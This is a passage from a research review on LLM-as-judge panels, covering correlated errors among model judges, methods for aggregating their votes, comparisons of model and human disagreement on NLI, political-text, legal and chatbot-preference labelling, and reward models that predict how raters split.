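On the MNLI items, the mean correlation was 0.391. With nine judges the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the panel contains 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. The actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same answer, 2.16. More judges of the same kind would add little. Five judges already give 1.96 effective votes, and a panel of any size with this mean correlation would stay below 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

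| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten simulated people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

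The last row comes from a simulation. Kohli measured how often each judge confused each pair of labels, separately for items with low, medium and high human entropy, then drew the nine votes independently at those rates. All the judges could therefore do worse on hard items, but their votes were not otherwise linked. This adjustment explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall on MNLI, and using ten levels of difficulty instead of three raised that to 13.5 percent. Human entropy is an imperfect guide to what a model finds hard. Two items may divide people equally while only one contains a phrase that misleads models, and the simulation treats both the same.

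### Unanimity and disagreement in the panel

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and on 29 of these, or 9.1 percent, the label differed from the human majority. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would be wrong on about 0.02 percent of the items they all agreed on. The panel still matched the human majority more often when it was unanimous (90.9 percent of items) than when at least one judge dissented (63.1 percent).

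The panel's disagreement was a weak guide to disagreement among people, with a rank correlation of 0.30 between panel entropy and human entropy across items. Having only nine votes per item lowers this correlation somewhat, but the panel's vote shares also differed from the human split. The total variation distance between them averaged 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least, which is where the human split contains the most information. By comparison, if people divide 60, 30 and 10 percent over three labels, the votes of nine randomly chosen people will be about 0.17 from that split on average.

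### What nine people would score

Nine human raters would also provide fewer than nine effective votes, so nine is the wrong target for this panel. A human "error" here is a label that differs from the majority's, and these are more common on contested items. This alone makes people's errors correlate. Kohli estimated the effect by drawing ten labels per item from the 100 human labels, which gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. For nine labels, the size of the AI panel, the formula gives about 5.5 for MNLI, 4.6 for SNLI and 3.9 for αNLI.

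Drawing labels this way treats raters as interchangeable. A simulated rater is a new random person on every item, with no lasting habits, whereas each AI judge is the same model throughout. The human figures therefore describe a panel of unrelated people. Ten real people from the same town, or trained by the same supervisor, might interpret sentences in similar ways and so supply fewer effective votes.

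A panel that drew its votes from each item's human split would behave exactly like these simulated raters, so their score is also the score a perfect match would get. A higher score would not mean a better match. Nine judges who guessed at random would have uncorrelated errors, and therefore nine effective votes, but their votes would contain no information about the items.

### Prompts, reasoning and shared errors

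Kohli reran the MNLI test with a reworded prompt, with the labels in reverse order, and at temperature 0.5. The effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation of errors rose to 0.456, effective votes fell to 1.94, and accuracy fell to 69.2 percent. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Reasoning may also lead models to a stricter logical reading than ordinary raters use, much as DeepSeek-R1 focused on labelling guidelines in the hate-speech task.

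Choosing models from different developers did little to make their errors less correlated. Pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the remaining seven amounted to 1.93 effective votes.

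Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, using two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, where most questions had more options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. This suggests that replacing a panel's members with more accurate models may make their votes less independent.

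Shared errors also distort judging directly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of two specialised "decision models" also correlated with those of LLM judges. The correlation persisted when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive models. Possible causes are shared training, overly literal reading, conventions that the scoring instructions leave unstated, and disagreement among the human raters. The researchers could not separate these with their data.

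### When the majority label is the wrong standard

Kohli's measure counts any vote against the human majority as an error, including a vote for a defensible minority reading. This is a serious problem on ChaosNLI, where people disagree about many items. If people split 55 to 45 and all nine judges choose the minority reading, the measure counts nine correlated errors, even though almost half of people share that reading.

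The 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong show that this happens often. Of these, 36 were in the third of items with the highest human entropy. On average, 35.3 percent of raters chose the panel's answer, and on 22 of the 51 items no label had the support of half the raters. Many of these errors are minority readings, so the 9.1 percent error rate overstates how often a unanimous panel is simply mistaken.

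The objection does little to show that the panel's spread matches human disagreement, though. If 35 percent of people support an answer, the chance that nine randomly chosen people all give it is less than 1 in 10,000. A panel that gives it unanimously misrepresents the split, even if the answer is reasonable. Errors also correlated on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and the panel had 2.67 effective votes there. They correlated on Kim and colleagues' questions too, which had answer keys rather than majority labels.

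Li and colleagues collected votes from 32 judges on the same three datasets and, instead of using the majority label, measured the squared distance between the panel's vote shares and the human split. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would, on average, come equally close. The answer was 2.3 people for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for αNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, a somewhat different panel of 32 judges matched the human split about as well as 1.5 people.

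They also separated errors that were constant across items, such as overusing one label, from errors that varied. The constant errors made up 11 percent of the squared distance on MNLI, 5 percent on SNLI and almost nothing on αNLI. Subtracting a panel's average bias would therefore leave most of the mismatch, as it did for single models on the emotion labels.

A single judge can do better than this if it predicts how people split instead of voting. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) reports that one judge's predicted distribution on ChaosNLI was worth about five human labels. Li and colleagues estimated their figure differently, so the two are only roughly comparable. The prediction's error was still about three times what sampling noise among the raters would produce, and the judge's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

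### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

On ChaosNLI the judges interpreted short sentences. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied how 42 judges assessed the quality of chatbot answers in Indian languages, using two collections of answers. Their clearest results come from five of the judges, who scored 1,182 answers, in eight languages, that had also been scored by three people. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two judges, two people, or a judge and a person.

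| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. They were responding to different features of the answers than people were, so the panel resembled a group of human raters only in its amount of disagreement. Most of the gap closed for task quality, which asked whether an answer met requirements that a rater could check.

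The contrast rests on a single checkable rubric, and the line between checkable and subjective rubrics is debatable. Mukherjee and colleagues classify hallucination, meaning invented facts, as subjective, though a rater with time and sources could often check whether a fact was invented. They also report agreement on scores, not whether judges disagree on the same answers as people do.

They then tested whether a larger panel would help by comparing the average of several judges with the average of two people. On task quality, the average of two judges matched those two people better than the third person did. On the other rubrics, even an extrapolation to infinitely many judges fell slightly short of the third person. The extrapolated correlation was about 0.40 on linguistic acceptability, against 0.43 for the third person, and 0.43 on hallucinations, against 0.44. This is a poor result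 because an average of unlimited judges should easily beat a single person if the judges' errors are independent.

### Getting more from correlated votes

Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Dawid and Skene's method, which needs no human labels, lowered it to 70.7 percent, but on αNLI, where that method did best, it closed 10.5 percent of the gap to independent judges. A third method, with weights based on the correlations between judges, closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on αNLI. Kohli concluded that no weighting scheme could overcome the correlation.

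That conclusion is too strong, because the effective number of votes describes only what averaging the votes can achieve. Suppose each judge calls half of all toxic comments toxic, and also half of all harmless ones, so that no single vote is informative. But suppose the judges mostly vote together on toxic comments and split about evenly on harmless ones. A 9 to 1 vote in either direction then suggests a toxic comment, and a 5 to 5 vote suggests a harmless one. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that in cases like this a rule that uses the pattern of agreement approaches perfect accuracy as judges are added, while any rule that assumes independence does no better than guessing the more common label.

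Their practical method, borrowed from the physics of magnets, uses the votes alone to estimate how strongly each judge tends to vote one way and how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. With ten judges, replacing a simple majority vote with this method raised accuracy from 80.4 to 91.2 percent on the relevance of search passages, from 69.5 to 79.2 percent on toxicity, and from 56.1 to 80.1 percent on the correctness of summaries.

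Only part of this improvement comes from modelling dependence between judges. On summaries, a weighted vote that assumed independence already reached 73.7 percent, so most of the gain came from correcting individual judges. On toxicity, the same weighted vote gained nothing, so the whole improvement came from modelling dependence. All three tasks had two possible labels, and Balasubramanian and colleagues scored against one correct label per item. Their results therefore show that correlated panels contain usable information that a vote count misses, but not that the method recovers the human split.

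Human labels offer another way to use a correlated panel. Yanran Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues against the common practice of keeping only the most accurate judges. Given enough labelled items, a developer can learn how often each combination of votes goes with each answer. Extra votes then can't make the best possible probability estimate worse, because the developer can ignore them. They improve it whenever they add information. A judge right 30 percent of the time is as useful as one right 70 percent of the time, since its votes can be reversed. If judges err independently, only a judge right exactly 50 percent of the time is useless.

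A weak judge's dissent can also improve confidence estimates, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a strong judge is right on 95 percent of the items where a weak judge agrees with it and 60 percent of the items where the weak judge disagrees, and that the two kinds of item are equally common. The strong judge's answer is always the better choice, so adding the weak judge doesn't improve accuracy. But without the weak judge, the best confidence is 77.5 percent on every item, and the mean squared error of that probability is 0.174. With the weak judge, confidence can be set to 95 or 60 percent depending on whether the two agree, and the error falls to 0.144. The same reasoning applies when the target is the answer of a randomly chosen person, where the best estimate is the expected human split.

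Yanran Li's experiments are much less convincing than this argument. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, calibration raised accuracy from 74 to 99.9 percent, although it only adjusted the panel's combined score with a smooth curve. The most likely explanation is that the correct answer nearly always had the same code in the data, so the curve could learn to predict that code regardless of the votes.

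Li and colleagues provide better evidence for keeping weaker judges. They took the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two with others. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, they found a replacement that raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and brought it closer to the human split. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The swaps helped because the strong judges had been duplicating each other. Finding these swaps required human labels, so a developer couldn't identify them from the votes alone.

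The number of labels also limits how much a developer can learn about combinations of votes. Seven judges who can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" produce up to 3⁷, or 2,187, different patterns. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared a separate estimate for every pattern with simpler weighted votes, using between 20 and 800 labelled items. The weighted votes had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of those. In artificial data where the answer depended on a particular combination of six votes, the separate estimates did better once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

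Calibration worked far better on RewardBench than on Arena100K. On RewardBench, where the better answer is known, the mean squared error of the simpler methods fell to 0.023. On Arena100K, which records which of two chatbot answers a user preferred, their error was still 0.232 after 400 labels, close to the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent for every pair would score. The judges may have missed what users cared about, or users may have disagreed with one another. If users would split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect forecast of the split would score 0.21. The data can't show which explanation is right because they include only one user's choice per pair.

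## Thirteen models on political texts: evidence that models and people divide on the same items

Political scientists often sort thousands of speeches, news reports or survey answers by topic. They write a codebook that defines a category and gives rules for applying it, and then people or models label each text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used labeling tasks like these in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* to test whether models disagree about the same texts as people do. They found a much clearer match than the studies of emotions and sentence pairs did.

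Thirteen models and three people labelled the same 1,400 political texts, 100 drawn at random from each of 14 published studies. For each study, they used its codebook to label one yes-or-no category, such as negative campaigning or fiscal policy. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three people were the paper's authors, Harvard doctoral students trained in political science. They didn't discuss hard cases with each other, since that would have given them guidance that the models lacked.

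The coders' agreement varied widely. Two coders gave the same label to 98.7 percent of texts on negative campaigning but only 53.3 percent on emotive rhetoric, about what guessing would produce. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the studies into two groups of seven using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

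They measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity, 2p(1−p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". This is twice the variance of the votes and ranges from 0 when the models are unanimous to 0.5 when they split evenly.

| Studies | Texts on which coders agreed | Model disagreement on these | Texts on which coders split | Model disagreement on these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
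| Seven with higher coder agreement | 565 | 0.075 | 135 | 0.250 |
| Seven with lower coder agreement | 440 | 0.085 | 260 | 0.239 |

In both groups, the models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the coders as on texts that did not. For scale, a 12 to 1 vote among 13 models has an impurity of 0.14, and an 11 to 2 vote has an impurity of 0.26.

Three coders from one university are a narrow sample of people, so Nakamura and colleagues also compared the models with the original coders of other studies. One study, of nostalgia in party manifestos, had four coders. Model disagreement was 0.163 on items where those coders reached a majority and 0.304 where they did not. For a study with six coders and three categories, the corresponding figures were 0.276 and 0.364, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

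The paper then reversed the test, choosing texts by how much the models disagreed and having five specialists in the relevant subjects label them. The specialists agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60 percent of the time where the models agreed least. The test covered only 40 texts from two studies, but the result makes it unlikely that the coders disagreed merely because they lacked expertise.

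Repeated runs of a single model predicted disagreement among the coders less reliably. Seven open models labelled every text ten times at temperature 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41 percent of the texts that divided the coders and 11 percent of the others. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B also changed their labels significantly more often on the texts that divided the coders, but the other four models did not. Changing the prompt worked better, with six of the seven models varying more on those texts across 64 versions of each prompt.

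### Unclear rules as a shared cause

People and models may divide on the same texts because the codebooks don't settle how to label them. In one speech to the United Nations, the Maldives warns that environmental damage threatens the survival of its people. Coders had to decide whether this frames climate change as a security threat. The codebook lists existential harm as a borderline case but doesn't give a label for it. In another text, a British minister praises a colleague's campaign for her local hospital, and the codebook for emotive rhetoric has no rule about such parliamentary courtesies.

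General features of the text were much less informative. Nakamura and colleagues tested six, including length, rare words and negation. The coders disagreed more on longer texts, but none of the six features reliably predicted disagreement among the models. This fits the idea that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to a particular rule.

If an unclear rule causes disagreement, a clearer one should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a study of advice given to American presidents during Cold War crises. Coders decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 with a revised codebook. Most recent models also agreed better with the coders, several reaching 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

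The coders' improvement is hard to interpret, because they had already seen the texts and one of them wrote the new codebook. A separate experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning crowd workers to code the same 20 texts with either the original codebook (10 workers) or the revised one (12 workers). Disagreement among the workers was 0.42 with the original codebook and 0.29 with the revised one. Since the texts were identical and the workers had no stake in the result, the codebook must have caused a good part of the original disagreement.

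It is less clear which change to the codebook mattered. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions and rules, but their appendix prints the same definition and rules for both versions. The visible difference is four worked examples. They also revised the codebook for only one of the 14 studies in this experiment. Greater agreement doesn't always mean better labels. A rule that every unclear text counts as "no" would make coders agree more but could distort the concept they are trying to measure.

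### Similar texts, different proportions

The models disagreed on many of the same texts as people, but not always to the same degree. In the seven studies with higher agreement, two randomly chosen coders disagreed on 13 percent of texts, and the published figures imply a rate of about 12 percent for two randomly chosen models. In the other seven studies, the rate for coders was 25 percent, but the implied rate for models was only about 15 percent. Shared errors, which reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two effective votes, may explain some of this gap.

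The crowd workers differed from the models even more. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 Americans, who each labelled the ten texts from one study on which the models had disagreed most and the ten on which they had disagreed least. The workers' impurity averaged 0.24 on the texts with the least model disagreement, equivalent to an 86 to 14 split, and 0.38 on those with the most, equivalent to 75 to 25. As expected, the workers were more divided on the texts that divided the models, but they were not nearly unanimous even on the texts where the models were.

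Some of the workers' disagreement probably came from carelessness, since their labels agreed less with the coders' labels than the models' did (average alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33). But some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how ordinary readers understand political language, and the data can't separate the two. The panel is therefore a better stand-in for a few careful political scientists than for the public.

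The choice of texts may also explain why the match looks stronger here than in Kohli's test, where panel entropy and human entropy had a correlation of 0.30. Most ChaosNLI items were chosen because they divided people, whereas Nakamura and colleagues sampled at random, and their coders agreed unanimously on 72 percent of the texts. Separating clear texts from disputed ones is easier than ranking disputed texts by how disputed they are. For the crowd workers' 280 texts, which were all among the most or least disputed, the published regression implies a correlation of about 0.43 between the models' disagreement and the workers'.

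Because the panel mixes strong and weak models, its disagreement may reflect differences in ability rather than several defensible readings. Small models may fail on difficult texts that large ones label correctly, and people may find the same texts difficult. Comparing the main results with those from a panel of only the strongest models would help to test this.

The main test also used only yes-or-no labels, and its questions were about what a text says, such as whether it criticises an opponent. People with opposed politics can often agree on that. The results don't show whether models and people would disagree on the same questions when asked which policy is better.

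### When a model can answer "hard to say"

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, ten recent models and three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. One question was whether the opinion relies on the text of a law or on its purpose. Each question had two opposing answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say".

All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. Part of this pattern comes from the test's design, because with only three options, three different answers always include a "hard to say". The models may therefore have matched the annotators' doubts about what an opinion implies rather than firm disagreement between two readings. The two-to-one splits are better evidence that the models match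 disagreement, although some of them also include a "hard to say".

For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch with annotators was that the model chose "hard to say" while the annotator chose a side. So a model can choose "hard to say" more often on disputed questions and still choose it too often overall.

Several of the questions concern values, but annotators reported the view expressed in each opinion, not their own. They agreed least on whether an opinion expressed the view that the law should treat everyone identically or that it should correct for structural disadvantage. On that question, pairs of annotators agreed only 50.8 percent of the time. Their disagreement was about interpretation, so it provides little evidence about how models would handle a value conflict.

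### How pooled human labels can flatter a judge

Comparisons between models and people can make the models look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines a common method from software engineering. Researchers combine several people's ratings of an item into one label, such as the median. They then compare the model's agreement with that label to the people's agreement with one another. This favours the model, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than a single person's rating.

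In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. On the half with the most disagreement, GPT-4's agreement (alpha) with the median human rating was 0.63, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.40. He et al. then compared each person with the median of the other five. This raised the human figure to 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's.

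Studying only disputed items creates a second problem, which a fairer label doesn't remove. If researchers select items because certain raters disagreed on them, those raters will necessarily agree poorly on them, and anyone who played no part in the selection will tend to look better. On summaries of code to which three people gave three different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo led the human raters by 0.43. He and colleagues then put one of the three people in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

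Nakamura and colleagues' main comparison avoids both problems. It sorts texts using only the coders' votes, with no pooled label, and then measures how much the models disagree with each other. To measure agreement between models and people, they also compare each model with individual coders. Using the coders' majority label instead would have raised the models' average alpha by 0.08.

In the seven studies with lower agreement among the coders, every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha of 0.29 to 0.44 with the coders, compared with 0.28 among the coders. This doesn't show that the models were better, because these studies were selected for low agreement among the coders.

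The other result comes from a test that held out one coder at a time. In the studies with higher agreement, models matched the held-out coder on 89 percent of texts where the other two coders agreed and 66 percent where they disagreed. A drop like this could occur even if all 13 models gave identical answers, because on a text that splits people evenly, any answer will match a randomly chosen person only half the time. The test shows that people are harder to predict on disputed texts, but not that the models are more uncertain there.

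The finding that models agree with people as well as people agree with each other also doesn't hold for every task. He and colleagues made nine comparisons on software tasks, using the best judge from each original study. In all nine, the judge agreed less with individual raters than the raters did with one another, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 as the judge did not consistently improve agreement.

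### Choosing texts for human review

Model disagreement can help researchers find unclear rules even when models don't divide in the same proportions as people. Nakamura and colleagues propose that researchers first label a small random sample by hand and fix the problems they find in the codebook. Researchers would then run several models on more texts, read the ones on which the models disagree, and revise the codebook until clearer instructions stop helping. Unlike choosing items by estimated judge ignorance, this procedure aims to improve the rule. The random sample is essential because disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes.

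*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) supports this use. Three strong models (GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, and the models' accuracy fell as they disagreed more. Prompting models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' own writing, produced little variation. Models from different providers varied much more than models from the same provider. This variety may help to find difficult texts, but Kohli's results suggest that it doesn't make the models' votes close to independent.

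Some texts will remain ambiguous under any reasonable codebook, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a category's share of the texts as a range. Suppose 120 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous, and 300 of the other 880 belong to the category. The share is then between 30 percent, if none of the ambiguous texts belong, and 42 percent, if all of them do.

Reading every text to find the ambiguous ones would be expensive, so the method uses model disagreement as a first estimate and corrects it with a random sample that people review. Let Â be the estimate for a text, A the reviewer's verdict (1 if ambiguous, 0 if not) and π the probability that a text is reviewed. Unreviewed texts keep the value Â, and reviewed texts get

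Â + (A − Â)/π

If π is 0.1, each reviewed text represents ten, so its correction counts ten times. On average, this removes any bias in the models' estimates of ambiguity. If model disagreement is a poor guide to ambiguity, the range becomes less precise but not systematically wrong. The simple version assumes that the labels on unambiguous texts are correct, but an extension lets reviewers correct those too.

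Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches. The original study had found that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely to present climate change as a security threat, and small island states less likely. Reviewers judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages to be ambiguous. Choosing different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. A standard correction that treated the human majority label as the truth gave much more precise estimates, but only because it assumed that every passage had one right label.

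## Chat answers on which raters divide

Nakamura and colleagues' coders could settle some of their disagreements by improving a codebook. People who compare two chatbot answers rely more on their own idea of a good answer, and their disagreements seem harder to predict. Choosing between chatbot answers was the only task on which Ni and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier learned almost nothing about where raters disagree.

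In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined disagreements among people rating chat answers in two datasets, with prompts mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They either declared a tie or chose the better answer and marked it as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer on its own for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

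They define a pair as having diverging preferences if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had a significant preference. This was true of 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The definition covers three-to-one votes as well as even splits, and occasional slips can produce many three-to-one votes. Suppose one answer is better, and each of four raters independently picks the worse one 10 percent of the time. The raters will disagree on 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, or 34 percent, of pairs, even though they have the same taste. Excluding pairs with only slight preferences removes some of these slips, but the 39 percent figure alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement is genuine.

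### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled another 50 pairs per dataset and agreed fairly well on the causes (alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2). One pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
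| --- | --- | --- |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
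| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and received one answer of 356 words and another of 53. In another pair, the user made an ambiguous request for the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's qualities, and the other displayed its command prompt.

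Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but almost any two chatbot answers differ in length or format, so finding such a difference doesn't show that it caused the disagreement. Applying the same labels to pairs on which raters agreed would test whether these differences are more common when raters disagree.

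Most causes of disagreement have little to do with values. Refusals come closest, since a rater may have to weigh a user's wish for help against the risk of harm. Disagreements over refusals are fairly common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a collection about harmful requests, but rare in HelpSteer2. Matching human disagreement on HelpSteer2 would therefore show very little about value conflicts.

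### How often a judge names a winner

Zhang and colleagues then asked an LLM judge to compare the two answers in each pair, using the prompt from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. The judge could name a winner or declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when raters' preferences diverge.

| Human ratings | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
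| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences in opposite directions | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner just as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner 7.3 percentage points less often when they disagreed, but the difference disappeared on pairs where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. The difference could also be due to chance, since 500 test pairs would contain only about 120 with diverging preferences.

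The judge did name fewer winners when people agreed on a tie, so it could apparently recognise two answers of similar quality. This is different from recognising a dispute, which can arise when two very different answers each attract strong supporters.

This test doesn't measure how much a judge's verdicts vary across runs, because it counts ties in single verdicts. Suppose people divide 60 to 40 on a pair, and a judge picks the first answer in six of ten runs and the second in four. Its votes match the human split, but every run is counted as picking a winner. A judge that declares a tie in all ten runs would pass the test, even though its verdicts never vary. A tie may also be the wrong verdict on a three-to-one vote, since it's possible that none of the four raters thought the answers were equally good.

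On diverging pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. When both answers refused, it favoured refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help, which won 77 percent of comparisons and lost 12 percent. Refusals that simply stated that the model couldn't help won 22 percent and lost 71 percent.

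According to these figures, the judge had a consistent preference on questions that divided the raters. Most raters may have preferred the same answers, so the judge didn't necessarily depart from majority opinion. If the judge has the same preference on every run, repeated sampling will return nearly unanimous votes on these pairs.

### Why one score per answer can't reveal a dispute

The most common kind of reward model learns from human preferences and follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

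P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, starting from Llama 3 8B. They trained some on the majority label for each pair and others on every rater's label. On HelpSteer2, they also trained models to predict the 1-to-5 scores directly.

Majority labels remove the disagreement before training starts. Training on every label keeps it, but a single score per answer still can't represent it clearly, because a small difference between two scores can mean either a dispute or indifference. The best difference is zero if half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, and also if everyone finds the answers equally good.

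The regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores gave the two answers in a pair scores that differed on average by 1.57 where raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 where preferences diverged and 0.86 where raters agreed on a tie. Because the average for disputed pairs fell between the averages for the two kinds of agreement, no single cutoff could pick out the disputed pairs.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model could detect pairs of answers on which raters' preferences diverged significantly, treating a small difference in the model's scores as a sign of divergence. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random other pair, for which guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.400 and 0.494, slightly worse than guessing.

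Nemotron, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest score, 0.400. A score below 0.5 can still be useful, because reversing the ranking turns 0.400 into 0.600. Large differences between the scores Nemotron gave to answers were therefore a moderately good sign of a dispute. This fits the idea that raters disagree strongly only when the answers differ noticeably. It also means that some of the failure came from looking for disputes where the differences were small.

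### Predicting a mean and a variance

To represent disputes separately from ties, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts two numbers for each answer. The mean μ is how highly people rate the answer on average, and the variance σ² is how much their ratings differ. The difference between the rewards of two answers then follows a bell curve with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

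The correlation ρ accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar answers alike. During training, ρ equals the share of raters who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed boundaries divide this curve into regions, one for each label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. The same boundaries with negative signs apply to B. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of raters who would choose that label. Training minimises the KL divergence between these predictions and the raters' actual labels, so the model is trained to predict how raters split rather than only the majority label.

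For example, two answers can have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79 percent of raters will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20 percent will declare a tie and 23 percent will have a significant preference for each answer. An ordinary reward model would give a difference of zero in both cases.

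To detect disputes, Zhang and colleagues computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where μ is an answer's average quality, σ is the variation between raters, and λ was tuned on 500 separate pairs. The value is low when raters vary a lot compared with the difference in average quality between the two answers. On HelpSteer2, they also tested a classifier that predicts what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It treats an answer as divisive if the product of the predicted shares for 1 and 5 is high.

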